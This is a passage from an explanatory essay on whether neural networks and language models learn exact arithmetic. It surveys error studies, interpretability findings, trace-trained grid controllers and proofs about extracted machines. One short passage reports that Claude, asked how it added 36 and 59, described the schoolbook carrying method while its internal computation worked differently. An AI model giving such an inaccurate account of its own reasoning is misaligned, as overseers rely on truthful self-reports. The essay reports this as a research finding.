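The most detailed study of addition without written working is *AI-rithmetic*, published by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google in February 2026. They asked models "What is A + B? Write just the answer," using 100 random pairs of equal-length numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. Bie and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the right number. They don't report how much hidden reasoning GPT-5 and the Gemini models did before replying, so these models may have worked through the sums despite the prompt.

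The accuracy of all six models fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits, though some models did better on certain longer sums than on shorter ones. Larger models were generally more accurate, but Bie and colleagues doubt that scale alone will solve the problem, because addition needs only a few simple operations and the largest models still hadn't mastered them.

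Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10, as in answering 20 for 11 + 19. These two kinds accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced "runaway" answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

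Misalignment is closely related to how models group digits, which would not affect a rule that worked for all sums. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so a 20-digit number ends with a group of two. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, they most often did so by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma, which appear to process digits one at a time, typically shifted a number by one place.

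Close carry errors look more like random slips. A close carry occurs where a column adds up to 9 or 10, including any incoming carry, as about a fifth of columns in a random sum do. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 such columns and recorded where each model first went wrong. The results were roughly what would be expected if every close carry had the same, independent chance of error. Gemma 3 27B fit this pattern best, while several other models erred less often at the last close carry than at earlier ones.

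This differs from the imaginary adder with a limited carry, which always fails on the same sums. But even if errors in different columns are independent, errors in repeated attempts at the same sum may not be. A model could make the same mistake in the same column every time it is given that sum.

### Whether wrong products are near misses

In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day examined wrong answers in multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 products, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four digits. The models had to complete a prompt such as "34 × 29 =" immediately. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8% right, slightly more than the larger Qwen3.5-2B, which got 56.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 50.4%, Gemma-4-E2B 28.8% and Llama-3.2-3B 25.0%.

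Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the right answer by 1.1% on average. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong and right digits were both even or both odd in 92.7% of cases, compared with the 44% expected if it had picked a wrong digit at random. So if the right digit was 8, the model usually wrote 0, 2, 4 or 6, and seldom the neighbouring 7 or 9. Errors in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands places were more often off by one.

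Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity (whether it is even or odd) more reliably than the digit itself. This is plausible because a digit is determined by its parity and its remainder on division by 5. A model that lost only the remainder would make such errors, giving a wrong digit with the right parity. But the effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers and leave tests of their internal values to future work.

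### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, Anthropic traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59 and answers immediately. One path estimates roughly how large the answer is, giving something near 92. Another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned that explanation from text, separately from its own way of adding.

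Combining the two paths gives an exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by 10. A larger network could therefore make fewer errors just by estimating more accurately, without learning to carry. Sato took errors of this kind, off by exactly 10, as a sign of long multiplication.

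Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described a more geometric method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). According to Bolton and colleagues' summary, the paper found that language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, and compute the helix position of a + b from the positions of a and b.

Suppose one turn of the helix covers ten numbers. Then 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the angle of every number ending in 5. The height along the helix gives the number's size, which distinguishes 95 from 85. The angles work as they did in the small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, but the height lets the network represent sums that would otherwise wrap round. Zhou and colleagues had reported a similar split in 2024. In the models they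 studied, some layers used slow waves to approximate the size of an answer, while the attention layers used fast waves to find remainders.

In the third account, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". As Bie and colleagues describe it, a problem activates several independent, flawed mechanisms that all raise the score of the right answer. Suppose one mechanism raises the score of every answer between 90 and 99, and another raises the score of every answer ending in 5. Each supports many wrong answers, but only 95 gets support from both.

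All three accounts describe a network that combines partial information about the answer, and none describes the school method of carrying from right to left. They differ on how regular the process is. Adding angles is a single rule that works the same way for every pair of numbers. A network that followed it precisely enough would be exact over its whole range, as the modular network was. A network that relies on a collection of heuristics may fail on problems where too few of them apply, and those problems need not follow any pattern.

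Some of this conflict may come from describing the same mechanism in different ways. A mechanism that favours answers ending in 5 could be reading a circular code for the last digit. The research teams also studied different models. Nikankin and colleagues mainly used Llama models, on numbers short enough to be a single token, and Anthropic's example uses only two-digit numbers. These accounts explain how models do small sums in one pass, but explain little about how they add 100-digit numbers or what they do when they write out steps.

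### A carry that depends on rounding

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied longer sums. They had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, add three 10-digit numbers without written steps. They propose that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the ones add up to 11 and the tens to 14. The carry potential for the hundreds place is therefore

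14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

Rounding this down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the carry makes that 6, so the answer is 651.

In their account, the network's estimate of the potential contains random noise, and an error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fit the model's errors best. At a potential of 1.51, noise of that size would almost never cause an error. At 0.98, it would push the estimate above 1 about 34% of the time. The measured error rates rose sharply near whole numbers and fell between them. The account also fits the close carry errors of larger models, since a column that adds up to 9 or 10 puts the potential for the next place between 0.9 and 1.1.

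Two experiments support this account. In the first, Wen and colleagues shifted the network's internal values in the direction that leads from one carry to the next, and the digit it wrote changed. Values near a boundary needed a smaller shift. In the second, they trained simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry potential from the network's last layer, then recomputed each digit from the two readings and got 86.7% of digits right. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they replaced the reading of the potential with the true carry, but only to 90.5% when they replaced the reading of the column sum with the true sum, so the carry was the less reliable part.

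When 1 is added to a row of twenty 9s, the potential is exactly 1 at every place the carry passes through. Adding 0 instead would leave the potential slightly below 1, and three places from the end it would be 0.999. Noise of 0.05 would make 0.999 and 1 indistinguishable, so the network could only guess. In effect, it could look back only one or two places, and the noise would have to be ten times smaller for each additional place. On this account, a model that answers at once could keep getting more accurate as it grew without ever learning the rule.

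That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which covered one small model and one kind of sum. The account also doesn't transfer to multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products, it predicted the errors worse than a constant error rate would have.

### With written steps

Models do far better when they can work through a problem. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the difficulty of a product by multiplying the total number of digits in the two numbers by the number of nonzero digits. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a difficulty of 8 × 8 = 64. In tests from April 2026, GPT-5.4 dropped to 50% accuracy at a difficulty of about 69, Grok 4.20 at 70 and the older GPT-4o at 53. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to 100, and in an extended test it began to fail at about 360, which is roughly ten digits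 by ten. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, so much of its lead probably came from working through the products at length.

The latest comparison in which models could write out their steps is from 31 October 2026. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave language models 100 sums and 120 products, with up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. The three leading commercial models were set to high reasoning effort. The table shows how many answers were exactly right.

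| Model | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits (of 60) | Sums of 300 digits (of 20) | Sums of 1,000 digits (of 20) | Products of 2 to 20 digits (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 120 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Four models got every product right, including products of two 20-digit numbers. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did worse with written steps, getting 3 problems right with them and 23 without. With steps, its reasoning ran past the token limit on every problem except those 3.

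The token limit also explains many of the failures on long sums. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens in 9 of its 13 errors, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 17 of its 18 failures at 1,000 digits. These failures show that the models needed more tokens than the limit allowed, and aren't evidence that they added wrongly. GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors and Claude Opus 5.5's four came in answers finished well within the limit. Those answers looked just like right ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

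A perfect score on such a test is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that gets 120 products out of 120 right could still have an error rate of up to about 2.5%. Random sums also rarely contain long chains of carries, so the imaginary adder, which looks back only six places, would have had about a 99% chance of getting all 100 sums right. Mohsenvand's test therefore can't distinguish it from a model that has learned to add.

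Testing long carries alone wouldn't settle the question either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports addition results for three stages of post-training, pooling answers with and without written steps. Problems with long chains of carries were the easiest group, with accuracy between 96.8% and 100%. A group designed with distracting carries was the hardest, at 65.6% to 73.8%. Long chains may be easy because they look regular, so a model could pass the row-of-9s test but fail on sums that look more ordinary.

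Reasoning doesn't remove every small error. In January 2026, Sato found that GPT-5.2 in the web interface often accepted the unbalanced string of brackets even when it reasoned first.

### With code

Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it was the only system whose accuracy didn't fall significantly as the numbers grew. It usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. It made errors only when it didn't run any code or miscopied the result.

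### What scale has and has not achieved

Supporters of scale can point to two improvements in arithmetic. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had a wider error-free range. With written steps, leading models in October 2026 multiplied 20-digit numbers without an error, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro had begun to fail at about ten digits in April. The Qwen2.5 results are better evidence about the effect of size, because successive commercial models also differ in training data and how long they reason. A comparison of the two small Qwen3.5 models shows that an increase in size doesn't always help.

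Sceptics can reply that every zero-error horizon Sato found is finite. The leading models made no errors on Mohsenvand's products, but the test stopped at 20 digits and covered a tiny share of the possible problems. Mohsenvand certified a specially trained version of Qwen3.5-0.8B as exact for sums and products of any length. That network computes every digit itself, but an ordinary program shows it three cells of a worksheet at a time and writes down its answers. None of these studies shows that a language model can be exact at any length without an outside program to guide it or calculate for it.

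A model that reaches a limit may still have learned the right procedure, but sometimes make mistakes in carrying it out or run out of tokens before it finishes. GPT-6.1 Sol failed on 3 of its 40 longest sums, which had 26,000 places in total. Mohsenvand ran each problem only once. Repeating the three failed sums would help to show why the model got them wrong, because a faulty rule would produce the same error each time, whereas a random mistake would probably not recur in the same place.

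## Networks that have learned algorithms exactly, and what they were given

No test has yet settled whether a large language model has learned to add numbers of every length. Researchers have settled the question with a proof for some much smaller networks, but all of these networks were given more than questions and answers, such as a record of every step or a hand-designed memory.

### The Neural GPU and its long carries

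Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a network called the Neural GPU to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits. It made no errors when tested on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. The Neural GPU writes the whole problem into a grid of numbers and applies the same small update to every cell, once for each symbol of the input. A longer problem gets a larger grid and more updates, but the weights stay the same. Training was unreliable, and usually only a few of the 729 networks they trained for a task worked at 2,000 bits.

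A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested the network on less typical inputs. Their trained networks got more than 99% of random 100-digit sums right but failed when a carry had to travel a long way, which is the same fault the imaginary adder had. In random binary sums, a carry travels k places with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so the training data hardly ever includes one that travels more than 20. Including sums with long carries in the training data helped only with carries up to the length of those sums. Networks trained this way on 20-digit numbers could usually handle a carry of 20 places but not one of 30.

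Price and colleagues also trained 1,121 copies of a decimal adder from different random starts. In 94% of them, the error rate passed 50% once a carry travelled 7 to 9 places. Another 5.5% stayed below that rate until the carry travelled at least 33 places, and the best copy did so until 112. A rough extrapolation suggests that finding a copy that could carry through 1,000 places would take 200 million attempts. Networks trained to multiply had similar faults. One was almost perfect on random 100-digit numbers and could multiply 2 by 2, but it failed when 99 zeros preceded each 2.

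In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017), Freivalds and Liepins made training much more reliable. All their trained networks handled inputs 100 times longer than the training examples with less than 1% error. But a network with an error rate that low could still have the same fault as the imaginary adder.

### A program that calls itself

The Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas introduced in 2015, is a network that chooses which of several small programs to call next. For addition, one of these adds the digits in a column and writes down any carry, and another moves one column to the left. The network learns from a record of how a program runs, which shows every call and return.

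*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) used the same network with a different record. In the original version, the addition program repeats the two small programs in a loop, and the network's memory persists from column to column. The network can therefore learn to depend on irrelevant details, such as how many columns it has already added. In the new version, the program adds one column, moves left, and calls itself to add the rest. The network's memory resets to zero at every call, while the carry stays on the scratch pad, so the network processes the thousandth column in the same way as the first.

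This also makes it possible to prove that a network is exact. Only a limited number of combinations of digits, carry and end markers can appear in one column, and a longer sum only repeats them. If the network handles every combination correctly, it will add numbers of any length correctly. Cai and colleagues used this method for addition and three kinds of sorting, so a network that sorts lists of any length has existed since 2017. But the training record already divided each algorithm into parts and marked where each began and ended. Cai and colleagues hoped that later networks would learn this structure without being given it.

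### What inputs and outputs cannot identify

The Neural GPU learned from inputs and outputs alone. In 1967, E. M. Gold proved a limit on what any algorithm can learn in this way. Suppose a learner receives a function's inputs and outputs one pair at a time and names a program after each pair. It identifies the function "in the limit" if it eventually settles on a correct program and never changes its answer again. Gold's theorem is that no learning algorithm can do this for every computable function, even if the learner chooses the inputs. (The functions here are those that give an output for every input.)

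The proof builds a function that defeats a given learner. After any amount of data, the remaining outputs could be all 0s or all 1s. Both continuations are computable, so the learner must eventually settle on a correct program for each. No program is correct for both, so the learner must change its current answer on at least one of them. A computer can follow both continuations until that happens, keep the outputs up to that point, and repeat the process from there. The result is a computable function on which the learner never stops changing its answer.

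A learner that tries programs in order of length still faces this barrier. One counterexample is enough to reject a program that gives a wrong answer, but the learner can't always tell a program that will never answer from one that needs more time. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, show that the barrier disappears if the computation's running time is limited, or if the learner also gets approximate information about that running time. Schoolbook addition is fast, so Gold's theorem doesn't prevent a network from learning it from sums alone.

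Papazov and Flammarion also show that watching a computing agent act is enough to learn it. An agent with a fixed number of internal states must act after each symbol it reads, so a wrong guess about the agent can't stall and eventually predicts a wrong action. Some agents are still very hard to learn, because the amount of observation needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states.

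### Exact arithmetic from very wide networks

In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) proved a result about gradient descent in networks with a single layer of units between input and output. They let the number of units grow without limit, because the result of training then follows a known formula. A trained network's output for any input varies with its random starting weights, and the formula gives the average and spread of that output.

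Their training examples are instructions, which they call templates, rather than sums. The network's input is a short memory divided into small blocks, and each template specifies what to write if one block contains a certain pattern. To add 2 and 3, which are 10 and 11 in binary, the network processes both places at once. In the right-hand place, the digits are 0 and 1, and the matching template gives a 1. In the left-hand place, they are 1 and 1, and the matching template gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The carry followed by the two digits is 101, or 5. With longer numbers, the network may have to run several times to move the carries along, and its output is rounded to 0s and 1s after each run.

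The proof has to show that the templates do not interfere with each other. On average, the network's output is a weighted sum of what all the templates would write. Templates that match the memory get a positive weight w₁, and the others get a weight w₀ that is zero or slightly negative. If a bit should be 1, its average value is

w₁ + n·w₀,

where n is the number of non-matching templates that would also write a 1 there. This is positive as long as n is less than −w₁/w₀. For addition, n is never more than 1 and the limit is 4. If the bit should be 0, no matching template writes a 1 there, so the average is zero or negative. Rounding by sign therefore gives the right bit every time.

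A single network's output can differ from the average because its starting weights are random. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore train many networks and average their outputs before rounding. With enough networks, the probability that every sum of a given length is right can be made arbitrarily close to 1. The number of networks needed grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. For 10-bit numbers, 40 templates are enough to cover more than a million possible sums.

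They prove the same for binary multiplication and for an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is below zero. A computer with only this instruction can run any program, given enough memory. But the network's memory has a fixed size, and enlarging it means training again, so the result covers every sum of numbers of a chosen length but not addition at every length. The experiment, which trained networks with 50,000 units each, covered only rearranging bits.

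The templates also contain the whole algorithm, one rule at a time. The network does not have to discover any of the rules, but it still has to learn to combine them without interference, and György and colleagues' results show that this does not happen automatically.

### The same idea on graphs

The fixed memory is less of a problem if many copies of a small network work side by side. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) puts a copy at every node of a graph, such as every junction in a road map. All copies have the same weights, but each node has its own memory, which it updates in each round as it exchanges messages with its neighbours.

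The templates then only have to describe what one node does, and their number depends mainly on how many neighbours a node can have. For message flooding, in which every node passes a message on until it reaches the whole graph, the same trained network works on graphs of any size. Breadth-first search, depth-first search and the Bellman-Ford method for finding shortest paths need a different label for each node, so with labels of l bits they can handle at most 2ˡ − 1 nodes. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove exact learning for all four algorithms, and for any other algorithm that uses such local exchanges within limits on memory and the number of neighbours.

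The proofs again assume infinitely wide networks and an average over many copies. The theory requires thousands of copies even for short messages and few neighbours, so it was practical to train networks only for message flooding. On trees with seven nodes, accuracy reached 100% with far fewer copies than the theory required. Rounding before each exchange of messages was necessary, for the same reason that digital circuits need restoration. Without rounding, small negative values from several neighbours could add up and erase a bit, and the distortions grew from round to round.

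### A controller on an unlimited grid

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, November 2026) removes the limit on memory and no longer gives the network the algorithm's rules. It uses a small network to control a point that moves over an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, the network reads only the symbol in the current cell, writes a symbol there, and either stops or moves one cell left, right, up or down.

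For each task, the researchers wrote a controller by hand, which they call the expert, and recorded traces of it running. The traces list what the expert read and wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. The expert for binary addition adds 1 and 1 in 26 steps, which the table groups by purpose. Dots stand for blank cells, and the expert starts on the first 1.

| Steps | What the expert does | Upper row afterwards | Lower row afterwards |
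|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Finds the plus sign, steps back, and puts a marker (another plus sign) below the last digit of the first number | `·1+1` | `·+··` |
| 5–9 | Goes to the end of the second number and erases its last digit, a 1 | `·1+·` | `·+··` |
| 10–14 | Follows the lower row to the marker, goes up, adds the 1 by changing 1 to 0, and writes the carry to the left | `10+·` | `·+··` |
| 15–17 | Moves the marker one place to the left | `10+·` | `+···` |
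| 18–22 | Finds no more digits after the plus sign and erases it | `10··` | `+···` |
| 23–26 | Erases the marker and stops | `10··` | `····` |

The result is binary 10, or 2. The expert reads a 1 in the same cell at steps 1, 3, 5 and 13. It moves right at steps 1 and 5, moves down at step 3, and writes a 0 and moves left at step 13, so the symbol alone doesn't determine the action. The expert uses its 11 internal states to tell these situations apart, and a network trained on the traces has to learn what to remember.

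### How the controller remembers

The network's memory is a list h of d numbers. For every symbol x it has three tables of weights, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. When it reads x, it calculates

new memory = A[x] · h,

scores for what to write = B[x] · h,

scores for where to move = C[x] · h.

It then writes the highest-scoring symbol and makes the highest-scoring move. The dots stand for multiplying a table by a list, so each result is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The network has no step functions or sigmoids, and the only rounding is the choice of the highest score.

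This is enough to copy the expert exactly. Let h have 11 numbers, with a 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. At step 13 the expert is in state 5 and reads a 1, so it writes a 0, moves left and goes into state 6. In the table A[1], the column for state 5 therefore needs a 1 in the row for state 6 and 0 everywhere else. The same column has its 1 in the row for writing 0 in B[1], and in the row for moving left in C[1]. Many other weights produce the same behaviour, and training could find any of them.

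Papazov and colleagues trained the network by gradient descent to predict the expert's next action at every step of the traces. For binary addition they used 25 traces, namely the four sums of single digits and 21 random sums of numbers with up to three digits. The trained network passed tests on 5,000-digit numbers.

### Millions of correct actions in a row

To pass at a given length, a network had to match the expert's every action on ten random problems and on every pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit. The tests went up to 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Adding two numbers made of 5,000 ones takes 50,070,010 actions, because the expert carries each digit across the grid separately. The table shows the results for nine training schedules per task.

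| Task | Traces | Longest number in training | Longest length passed | Schedules that passed at this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

All nine binary adders got the random 5,000-digit sums right, so the four that failed did so on repeated digits, which were also the Neural GPU's weakness. More training did not always help. In one run, the network passed on random sums of 5,000 digits after 200,000 updates, only up to 1,258 digits after 300,000, and at 5,000 again after 400,000.

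The network's memory size doesn't have to match the number of states in the expert. Binary adders with memories of 8, 14 and 17 numbers also passed at 5,000 digits, and only one with a memory of 5 failed. The recipe doesn't depend on this particular update rule either, since two standard kinds of recurrent network learned binary addition and multiplication from the same number of traces.

Papazov and colleagues used 25 traces and put the Neural GPU's training set at about 200,000 examples. This comparison makes their training look easier than it was, because even the trace for 1 + 1 contains 26 labelled actions. The recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter had already added 5,000-digit numbers after training on 200 traces with at most three digits, but its traces, unlike the 25 traces, revealed the structure of the program.

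### Learning to run other programs

The same method produced a controller that works as a universal Turing machine, which reads a description of another machine from its memory and imitates it, as a computer runs software. The grid contains the program as a table of rules, each giving the next state, the symbol to write and the move for one combination of state and symbol. The input is in the row below. The controller has to look up the right rule, carry it out on the input, and return to the table. To shorten the distance it has to move, the researchers gave it three movable bookmarks that it can jump to.

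The network had 4,335 parameters. It learned from 75 traces in which the expert ran five programs on inputs of at most five symbols. One of the programs computes parity, which is hard for transformers to learn for longer inputs. The trained network passed tests of all five programs on inputs of 500 symbols. It also passed tests of five programs it had not been trained on, including one that reverses a string and one that copies a string. The longest of these tests took 15,316,822 actions.

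This goes further than learning addition. The network has learned how to follow rules, including rules that weren't in its training, so someone can give it a new algorithm by writing the program onto the grid, without training it again.

### False rules that fit every trace

Training on the traces does not guarantee that the network learns the right rule. To show this, Papazov and colleagues added three states to the expert for binary addition, so that it counts the digits of the first number and stops at the fourth. The altered expert behaves exactly like the original on all 196 pairs of numbers with up to three digits. Given 1111 + 1, it stops after four steps and leaves the problem unchanged. They also built a similar multiplier that fails when the first number has six or more digits.

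Even a training set with every possible short sum could not rule out the false adder, so something other than the training data must explain why a network that passes at 5,000 digits learned the right rule. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers trained adders and multipliers with two or three times as many numbers in memory as the expert had states. These larger networks had enough memory to represent the false rules, and five out of six still passed the full tests on each task, so a lack of memory does not explain why they learned the right ones.

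This is good evidence that networks can learn exact rules. György and colleagues' theorem shows that a learner needs some preference among the rules that fit its data, and here gradient descent had a useful one. Nobody has explained where it comes from. It may not just be a preference for the smallest machine. When the researchers translated two trained adders into finite machines, they got 22 and 17 states, compared with 14 for the false adder, though the translation may leave more states than necessary. The preference is also unreliable, since four of the nine binary adders in the first version of the experiment failed on repeated digits.

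### Why no general test is enough

Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take the descriptions of any two controllers and calculate a safe test length for them. A length is safe if agreement on all inputs up to that length guarantees agreement on all longer inputs. The result resembles the one on training lengths for transformers, but the proof is shorter.

The proof uses the halting problem, the fact that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. For any program, one can build two controllers that both run it for as many steps as their input has symbols. The controllers end with different actions if the program stops within that time, and with the same action otherwise. They therefore agree on every input only if the program never stops. If someone could calculate a safe test length, a computer could try all inputs up to that length and find out whether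 the program ever stops, which is impossible.

The unlimited grid causes the difficulty. An algorithm can always decide whether two finite machines that only read strings behave alike. A network with eleven 32-bit numbers is also a finite machine, but it has up to 2³⁵² states, far too many to inspect. To prove anything about such a network, the researchers first had to find a smaller machine that does the same thing.

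### From a network to a machine that people can check

They used two methods to extract such a machine. In the first, they let the trained network solve random problems and recorded its memory after every step. They grouped memories that were close together and treated each group as one state. If a group led to different actions after the same symbol, they started again with a smaller grouping distance. For binary addition, they extracted the machine with 22 states from 100 sums.

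The second method changes how the network stores its weights. Every column of A[x], B[x] and C[x] becomes a list of probabilities that add up to 1. After ordinary training, the researchers continued with an additional penalty for each column,

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The penalty is 0.5 for the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 for 1 and 0. As its weight increases, each column moves towards a single definite choice. Taking the largest probability in every column then gives a finite machine directly. For binary addition, this machine had 17 states. This version was harder to train, and on decimal arithmetic it failed to fit even very small training sets.

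OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that eight of the extracted machines behave exactly like the experts, and Papazov and colleagues verified them. The proof for binary addition begins with the fact that, after the expert has dealt with the last k digits of the second number, the upper row contains the first number plus the value of those k digits. The proof then divides the procedure into 27 phases, such as "propagate a carry", and lists which states of the extracted machine belong to each.

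The remaining step is to check a finite number of cases, 50 for the machine with 22 states. In each case, the machine must write the same symbol as the expert, make the same move, and arrive in a state that belongs to the next phase. If the two agree at the start and every step preserves the agreement, they always agree. A short program can check the cases, and the argument about phases extends the result to sums of every length.

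The other proofs cover decimal addition, both kinds of multiplication and the universal controller. The extracted universal machines correctly simulate every Turing machine that uses the symbols 0, 1 and blank, on every nonempty binary input. One of them has no rule for starting on a blank cell, so its proof has to exclude the empty input. Tests on ordinary inputs would have missed this gap.

### Carrying the proof back to the network

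The proofs are about the extracted machines. Applying them to a network requires showing that the network always acts like the machine extracted from it. For the probabilistic version, Papazov and colleagues give a condition that guarantees this.

They call the distance between the network's memory and an exact state "leakage". If the exact state is (1, 0, 0) and the memory is (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), the leakage is 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.1. Let ε be the largest leakage that ever occurs. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when the memory is exact, and ρ the largest rounding error in a score. The network always chooses the right action if

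μ > ε + 2ρ.

The weights for two competing actions lie between 0 and 1, so leakage can reduce the lead by at most ε. Rounding can lower the right action's score by up to ρ and raise the wrong action's score by up to ρ. With μ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the remaining lead is at least μ − ε − 2ρ = 0.78.

However, ε must hold for every input and every step, no matter how long the calculation. After the extra training, the largest probability in each column was within about a ten-millionth of 1 for arithmetic. But unlike the symbols on the grid, the network's memory is not rounded between steps. If each step moved a ten-millionth of the total to wrong states and none of it came back, less than 1% would be in the right place after 50 million steps.

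Some of what leaks probably comes back. In the extracted adder with 17 states, for instance, eight states lead to the same next state when they read a 0, so a memory spread over those eight would come together again. This may be why some networks of this type matched 50 million actions even before the extra training. But nobody has proved that the leakage stays within the limit.

For the networks of the first type, including the universal controller with 4,335 parameters, we must instead assume that the extracted machine would stay the same however many more runs the researchers added to the sample. The machine for binary addition stopped changing at the 4th of 100 runs, and the one for the universal controller at the 23rd of 100. The machine for decimal multiplication kept changing until about the 1,870th of 2,000 runs, so the evidence for the assumption is much weaker there.

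Anyone who only needs a correct adder can avoid these assumptions by running the extracted machine instead of the network. In that case, gradient descent has served as a search for a program, as in the hypothesis that deep learning is a form of program synthesis.

### How much of the algorithm people supplied

The designers arguably supplied the hardest parts of exactness. The grid provides a memory that never runs out and never decays. Choosing the highest score turns every action into a definite symbol or move, so small errors can't build up on the grid. The controller reads one cell at a time, so its input at each step has the same form whether the number is long or short. The network only has to learn a finite table of states and actions, as in modular addition, although here it also has to discover the states.

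The traces are a larger concession, because somebody had to know the algorithm and write an expert program before training could begin. These networks have therefore recovered known procedures rather than discovered new ones. They also saw every elementary action, which is far more detail than most worked examples contain.

But most of this help is general. The grid and the way of choosing actions contain no arithmetic, and the same training method worked for addition, multiplication and running programs. Computers also depend on a designed memory and on restoration, and people still say that they add. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that gradient descent produces exactness without help than against the claim that a network can learn an exact rule.

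Language models get roughly similar help from the text they build up, their choice of definite tokens and the worked examples in their training data. But a language model has to find the right place in a long text, whereas the controller reads only the cell it is on. Mohsenvand's certified version of Qwen3.5-0.8B avoided this difficulty because it also read only a few cells at a time.

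## Whether a learning agent must move from fuzzy to firm concepts

The controllers that learned exact addition on a grid started with no fuzzy concept of number, and training never required them to estimate that 36 + 59 is near 90. A network can therefore learn an exact procedure without first learning a fuzzy version of the concept, at least if it is given a record of every step.

Nobody has such records for most of what a general agent has to learn, and much of it may not need exactness. Whether an agent needs firm concepts to be capable is a separate question from whether it has to reach them through fuzzy ones. The best-studied example for both questions is number in humans, who can estimate quantities from birth and usually learn to count a few years later.

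### Estimating without counting

*Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* describes two ways in which infants judge quantities before they have number words. The parallel individuation system lets them track up to three or four objects exactly. For larger sets, they rely on the approximate number sense, which gives only an estimate.

How easily people can tell two large sets apart depends on the ratio between them. Somebody who can just tell 5 dots from 7 at a glance can also tell 50 from 70, but not 50 from 52. Psychologists measure this with the Weber fraction,

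(larger number − smaller number) / smaller number,

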